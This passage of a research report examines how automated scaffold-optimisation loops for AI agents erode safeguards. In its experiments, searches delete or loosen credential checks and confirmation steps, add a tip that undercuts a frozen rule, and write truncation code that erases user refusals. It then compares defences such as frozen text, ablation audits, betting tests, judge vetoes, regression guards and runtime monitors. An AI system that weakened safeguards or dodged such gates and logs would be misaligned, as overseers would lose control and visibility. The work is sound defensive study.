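Some safety features are easy to move outside the scaffold. If an interface like Xu's writes the log, no edit to the scaffold can stop the logging. The agent's account can lack permission to delete other services' entries, and a service can itself ask the owner before carrying out a deletion. When So and colleagues deleted the identity check from the policy text on τ²-bench, the tools still enforced it. A refusal rule is harder to move because an outside program would have to judge what each request means.

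A safety feature outside the scaffold still lowers the score if it takes up steps, so the search can raise the score by working around it. For example, a proposer could tell the agent to avoid commands that trigger a confirmation question. This may be harmless, or it may steer the agent toward a riskier command that the outside check doesn't cover.

### Frozen text and changed behavior

If a rule has to stay in the prompt, the developer can freeze its wording. So and colleagues tried this in four loops in which DeepSeek rewrote the credential agent's scaffold freely. Before each evaluation, the loop restored the parent's version of the credential rules and of the line naming each note's owner, and then applied the greedy gate. Sixteen candidates had changed only safety text, so the reset made them identical to their parents and the loop discarded them.

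| Gate in the free-form loops | Loops | Loops that weakened safety text | Ordinary tasks solved | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3 | 3 | 60.0% | 8.3% |
| Significance | 2 | 0 | 67.5% | 0% |
| Greedy, with safety text frozen | 4 | 0 | 72.5% | 1.9% |

The loops with frozen text made large gains over the starting scaffold, which solved 40%, without changing the safety rules. They also had the highest average of any free-form loops, but their lead over the significance gate means little, because the two loops that used that gate differed by 10 points, solving 63% and 73%.

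None of the four frozen scaffolds caused misuse with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, three of them each led to credential misuse in one of 40 runs, while the starting scaffold never did. The search had added a tip to one of the four, outside the frozen text, telling the agent not to use a step on extra profile or account checks unless a specific error occurred. The tip discourages what PROFILE requires, although PROFILE's wording was unchanged. A keyword search of the added lines did not flag the tip, but a judge model did.

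A model responds to everything in its context, so it may follow a newer or more specific instruction instead of a frozen rule, as probably happened with GEPA's note template and Qwen3-30B.

Code around the model can also defeat a frozen rule. All four models in Xu's experiments added code that shortens the conversation when it nears the model's input limit. The version by GPT-5.6 Luna guaranteed to keep only the system prompt and the task description. In tasks with a simulated user, the user's requests arrive as tool results, and this code deleted them. An owner's refusal would reach the clean-up agent in the same way, so similar code could erase the refusal while the rule requiring the question stayed in place. (Xu reports lost requests and timeouts, not a harmful action.)

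So and colleagues suggest locking every instruction about credentials, accounts or identity, wherever it appears, instead of locking one section of the prompt. That would probably have stopped both the tip and GEPA's template. But someone would have to define those subjects broadly enough, and locking more instructions leaves the search less to improve.

### Testing the scaffold without each safeguard

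Freezing also requires the developer to know which safeguards matter. An audit that measures the harm a child scaffold causes does not require this knowledge, but even with the large audit in the stress loops, the search removed backup safeguards.

So and colleagues therefore tried an ablation audit, which removes each safeguard from the child in turn and measures the harm without it. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers break code on purpose to see whether their tests notice. The gate works as follows:

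1. The child must first pass the greedy gate.
2. If the edit changes safety text, the gate removes one safeguard from the child and runs the result on 30 trap tasks. It repeats this for every remaining safeguard.
3. The gate rejects the child if any reduced version causes harm in more than 5% of its runs, which with 30 runs means two or more. It also rejects any child with fewer than two safeguards.

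The table compares this gate with others in loops that plant deletions. Each cell covers six loops with DeepSeek as the agent. The clean-up agent has three steps, so its safeguards lower the score a lot.

| Gate | Credential agent: loops unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Clean-up agent: loops unprotected | Ordinary tickets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 5 | 100% |
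| Significance | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 4 | 100% |
| Greedy + 120-run harm audit | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | not run | not run |
| Greedy + ablation audit | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 0 | 65% |
| Greedy + frozen CONFIRM | not run | not run | not run | 0 | 95% |
| Significance + limit on added harm | not run | not run | not run | 2 | 98% |

For the credential agent, the ablation audit used about as many trap runs as the harm audit, but it kept more safeguards in all six matched loops and led to much less misuse after the switch to Qwen3-30B. Agents from the ablation audit solved about as many ordinary tasks as those from the greedy gate.

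The ablation audit didn't keep the full margin of 2, mainly because 30 runs are too few. A reduced scaffold that causes harm 10% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing the check by causing harm in at most one of the 30 runs (0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹). Based on the larger pool of measurements, the gate wrongly accepted 4 of 22 deletions.

The ablation audit lowered the clean-up agent's task success by 35 points because it kept three safeguards in every loop, and each one uses some of the agent's three steps. Freezing only CONFIRM lowered task success by about 5 points, because the search could then delete everything else. But that scaffold has no backup if CONFIRM fails, and the developer had to know in advance that CONFIRM was the safeguard to keep. When safeguards lower the score this much, any remedy that keeps redundant ones will also lower it substantially.

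The gate in the last row of the table shows how a loose harm check can fail. It required the upper estimate of added harm, averaged over the whole batch, to stay within ten points. With about four traps among 40 tasks, harm in nearly every trap adds only about ten points to the average.

When DeepSeek rewrote text freely, the ablation audit was much less effective. It rejected only one of 17 candidates that had passed the greedy gate, and it let VERIFY weaken in all three loops. Misuse with Qwen3-30B was still only 0.8%, but the final scaffolds solved 55.8% of ordinary tasks, fewer than with any gate in the free-form table. The audit tests whether enough protection remains without one safeguard, so it can miss several being gradually loosened.

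The result also depends on which model runs the audit. When So and colleagues audited with Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the gate accepted no deletions in the planted loops, and the final scaffolds caused no misuse with either model. Auditing with a weaker model protects against a later switch to a similar model, but it may also block simplifications that would be harmless with the model the developer plans to deploy.

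### Stricter acceptance tests

Researchers can use a significance test without knowing what the safeguards are. Several 2026 proposals, including SAGE, refine this approach. PACE, by Zayx Shawn, uses anytime-valid tests. Such a test can work like a bet whose stake grows when the child wins a task and shrinks when it loses one. At the 5% level, the gate accepts the child only once the stake has grown twentyfold. If the child is no better than its parent, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks.

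So and colleagues simulated a betting test of this kind (not PACE itself). For the credential agent, the test cut the probability of losing protection by generation 200 from 79% under the ordinary significance gate to 12%. For the clean-up agent with three steps, it cut that probability only from 84% to 80%. Like alpha-spending, the test helps against drift but does little against selection. It also accepted a real 7.5-point improvement only 2% of the time and a real 27.5-point improvement 77% of the time.

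Other gates also check safety. *SafeEvolve* edits one component at a time, either the safety prompt or a library of safety skills, and leaves the tools fixed. It runs parent and child on the same tasks. The gate accepts the child only if it raises the average reward by a set amount without a decline in safety, success on ordinary tasks or quality of execution. Each accepted edit comes with its evidence and the information needed to undo it.

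A masked deletion could still satisfy all these conditions, because measured safety doesn't change and the agent may solve more ordinary tasks. SHE, a system Qu and colleagues published in 2026, has a stricter rule. According to So and colleagues, it accepts a safety edit only if safety improves and usefulness doesn't fall. A masked deletion doesn't improve safety, so it should pass only by luck. But this rule would be impractical in a search for better task performance, because it would also reject useful edits that have nothing to do with safety.

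Kumar, Talreja and Jha proposed semantic floors in 2026 because a safety check can remain in the scaffold but stop working. According to So and colleagues, a semantic floor tests whether an edited safety check still behaves like a reference version. This should catch an edit that stops a permission check from working. A text comparison could miss such an edit if it changes a function the check relies on.

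So and colleagues also projected the effect of 64 generations of planted deletions under a simple semantic floor, which requires only that the child stay protected. The scaffold never became unprotected, but its margin settled at 1, and expected misuse with Qwen3-30B was 34%. With the ablation audit, the projected margin was 1.58 and expected misuse was 16%.

A judge model can also veto edits that weaken a safeguard. When So and colleagues replayed the edits from their free-form loops through such a judge, they found that it would have blocked all seven accepted edits that relaxed a check and passed the other three. But on GEPA's edits, it would mostly have blocked stricter rules while passing the note template. The judge's task was to look for damage to four known safeguards, so it did not flag harm from a new instruction elsewhere.

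### Regression guards

A regression guard tests whether a change breaks something that used to work. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes new rules for itself while it works. A program outside the agent decides which rules to keep, and the agent can't edit that program, the evaluator or the saved cases.

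When the agent proposes a rule, the program applies it and replays up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are saved runs that scored well on some metric. The program keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale and no metric in any replayed case drops by that much.

Tayebati and colleagues tested this with four models on AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and two parts of τ²-bench. Of the 383 rules the replay test rejected, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211.

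Some of the 211 may be false alarms. Agents vary from run to run, a drop of 0.05 is small, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result. Still, this is useful evidence that fixing one problem often appears to damage something else.

After rules have accumulated, the guard replays every saved case under all the active rules. It fails the rule set if any case drops by 0.05 on any metric, even if others improve. This can reveal conflicts between rules that passed separately.

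Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the guard can detect. Their metrics cover task performance, such as completion and correct tool calls, so the guard would miss the loss of a confirmation step unless it made a saved case score worse. A developer could add safety signals to the metrics. The guard also can't detect damage to behavior that no saved case exercises. If there are no suitable cases to replay, the program only checks whether the original failure recurs in the next three sessions, and no cases are protected.

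Xu's experiments show this gap in coverage. After five rounds of evolution on five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol adapted its scaffold to a new benchmark, Claw-Eval. Each round replayed 20 old tasks it had already solved, spread evenly across the earlier benchmarks. The last update added a rule that made one category of tasks on an earlier benchmark, GAIA2, impossible to complete, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the old tasks the proposer saw before that update belonged to this category. Xu's loop only showed the replay results to the proposer and had no gate to reject regressions, but a gate using the same 20 tasks would also have missed this one.

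### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Checking each update separately can also miss harm that arises only when two updates are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* gives an example in which one update adds a person named Bob to the group that may access bank accounts, and another stores a new account in the agent's memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

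To look for such failures, the researchers used existing methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with Qwen3-32B as the model. They tested the updates in pairs, without any attacks, running each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair qualified only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and remained useful with each single update. The table shows how many qualifying pairs were unsafe when combined, and how many remained unsafe under three defenses.

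| Benchmark | Qualifying combinations | Unsafe with no defense | Unsafe with SHE's re-evaluation | Unsafe when checking every action | Unsafe with the new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

These add up to the 43 failing pairs. Of the 18 failing triples, 15 came from the 138 qualifying triples on AgentDojo and 3 from the 578 on Agent Security Bench.

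The 14% rate on AgentDojo does not estimate how common the problem is. All the tasks were variants of one refund calculation, the pool contained only 11 updates, and every pair included the same new tool. The 22 failures therefore probably come from a few underlying problems. The researchers say they were testing whether such failures can occur, not measuring how often they do in deployed systems.

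Testing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. With n versions of each of three component types (memory, prompts and skills, and tools), there are 3n² pairs and n³ triples that combine different types. Ten versions of each type make 1,300 combinations, and one more version of any type adds 120.

The monitor avoids most of this work by checking combinations only when the agent uses them. It keeps a graph in which each node is a version of a component and each link joins two or more versions that might affect the same action. When an update arrives, the monitor looks at nearby nodes and proposes new links, and a small model (Qwen3-8B) discards the implausible ones. When all the versions joined by a link are active in the same decision, the monitor checks the resulting action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

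This left at most 1.27% of the qualifying combinations unsafe on any benchmark (2 of 157 on AgentDojo). The monitor checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. The agent completed about as many tasks as with full checking, or slightly more.

The monitor's safety check used each benchmark's own definition of a violation, which the researchers also used to count failures. A developer may not have such a definition. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor runs its check at good moments, but not that it would detect a harm for which nobody has written a test.

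The monitor also only partly protects against deleted safeguards. A link must join at least two types of component, so two rules missing from the same prompt don't count as an interaction. If the graph links that prompt to a tool, the monitor may still catch the harmful action, but the rules will remain missing.

### Who has to list the safety features

Almost every remedy depends on a list that a person writes in advance.

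| Remedy | What someone must list | What happens to a safety feature nobody listed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The files or text the search may edit | It stays, unless it is in one of those files |
| Permissions outside the scaffold | The actions to block or confirm | The search can remove it from the scaffold |
| Frozen text | The passages to freeze | The search can delete or reword it |
| Significance test | Nothing | It usually survives for a while if it doesn't lower the score, but not if it lowers it a lot |
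| Harm audit or safety gate | The harms to test for | It is secure only if its loss causes a tested harm |
| Semantic floor | The safety checks and how each should behave | The search can remove it if the listed checks still work |
| Ablation audit | The harms and each safeguard | The gate judges its deletion by the score alone |
| Judge veto | The safeguards to watch | The judge may pass its deletion |
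| Regression guard | The metrics and saved cases | It is secure only if a saved case scores worse without it |
| Runtime monitor | What counts as an unsafe action | The search can delete it, but the monitor may block the resulting harm |

Only the allowlist tends to protect a feature that everyone forgot, because the search may not edit anything missing from the list. But a search needs to edit the prompt, the tools or the main loop to achieve much, and most safety features are in those places. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping safety code in separate files, but must first recognize it as safety code.

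Most of these remedies would not protect a log. Deleting a log causes no harm in a trap run, so a harm audit would accept the deletion, and an ablation audit would rate the scaffold just as safe without it. The runtime monitor checks actions, so it would not intervene. A significance test would only slow the loss. The safest place for a log is in code the search can't edit, such as Xu's execution interface.
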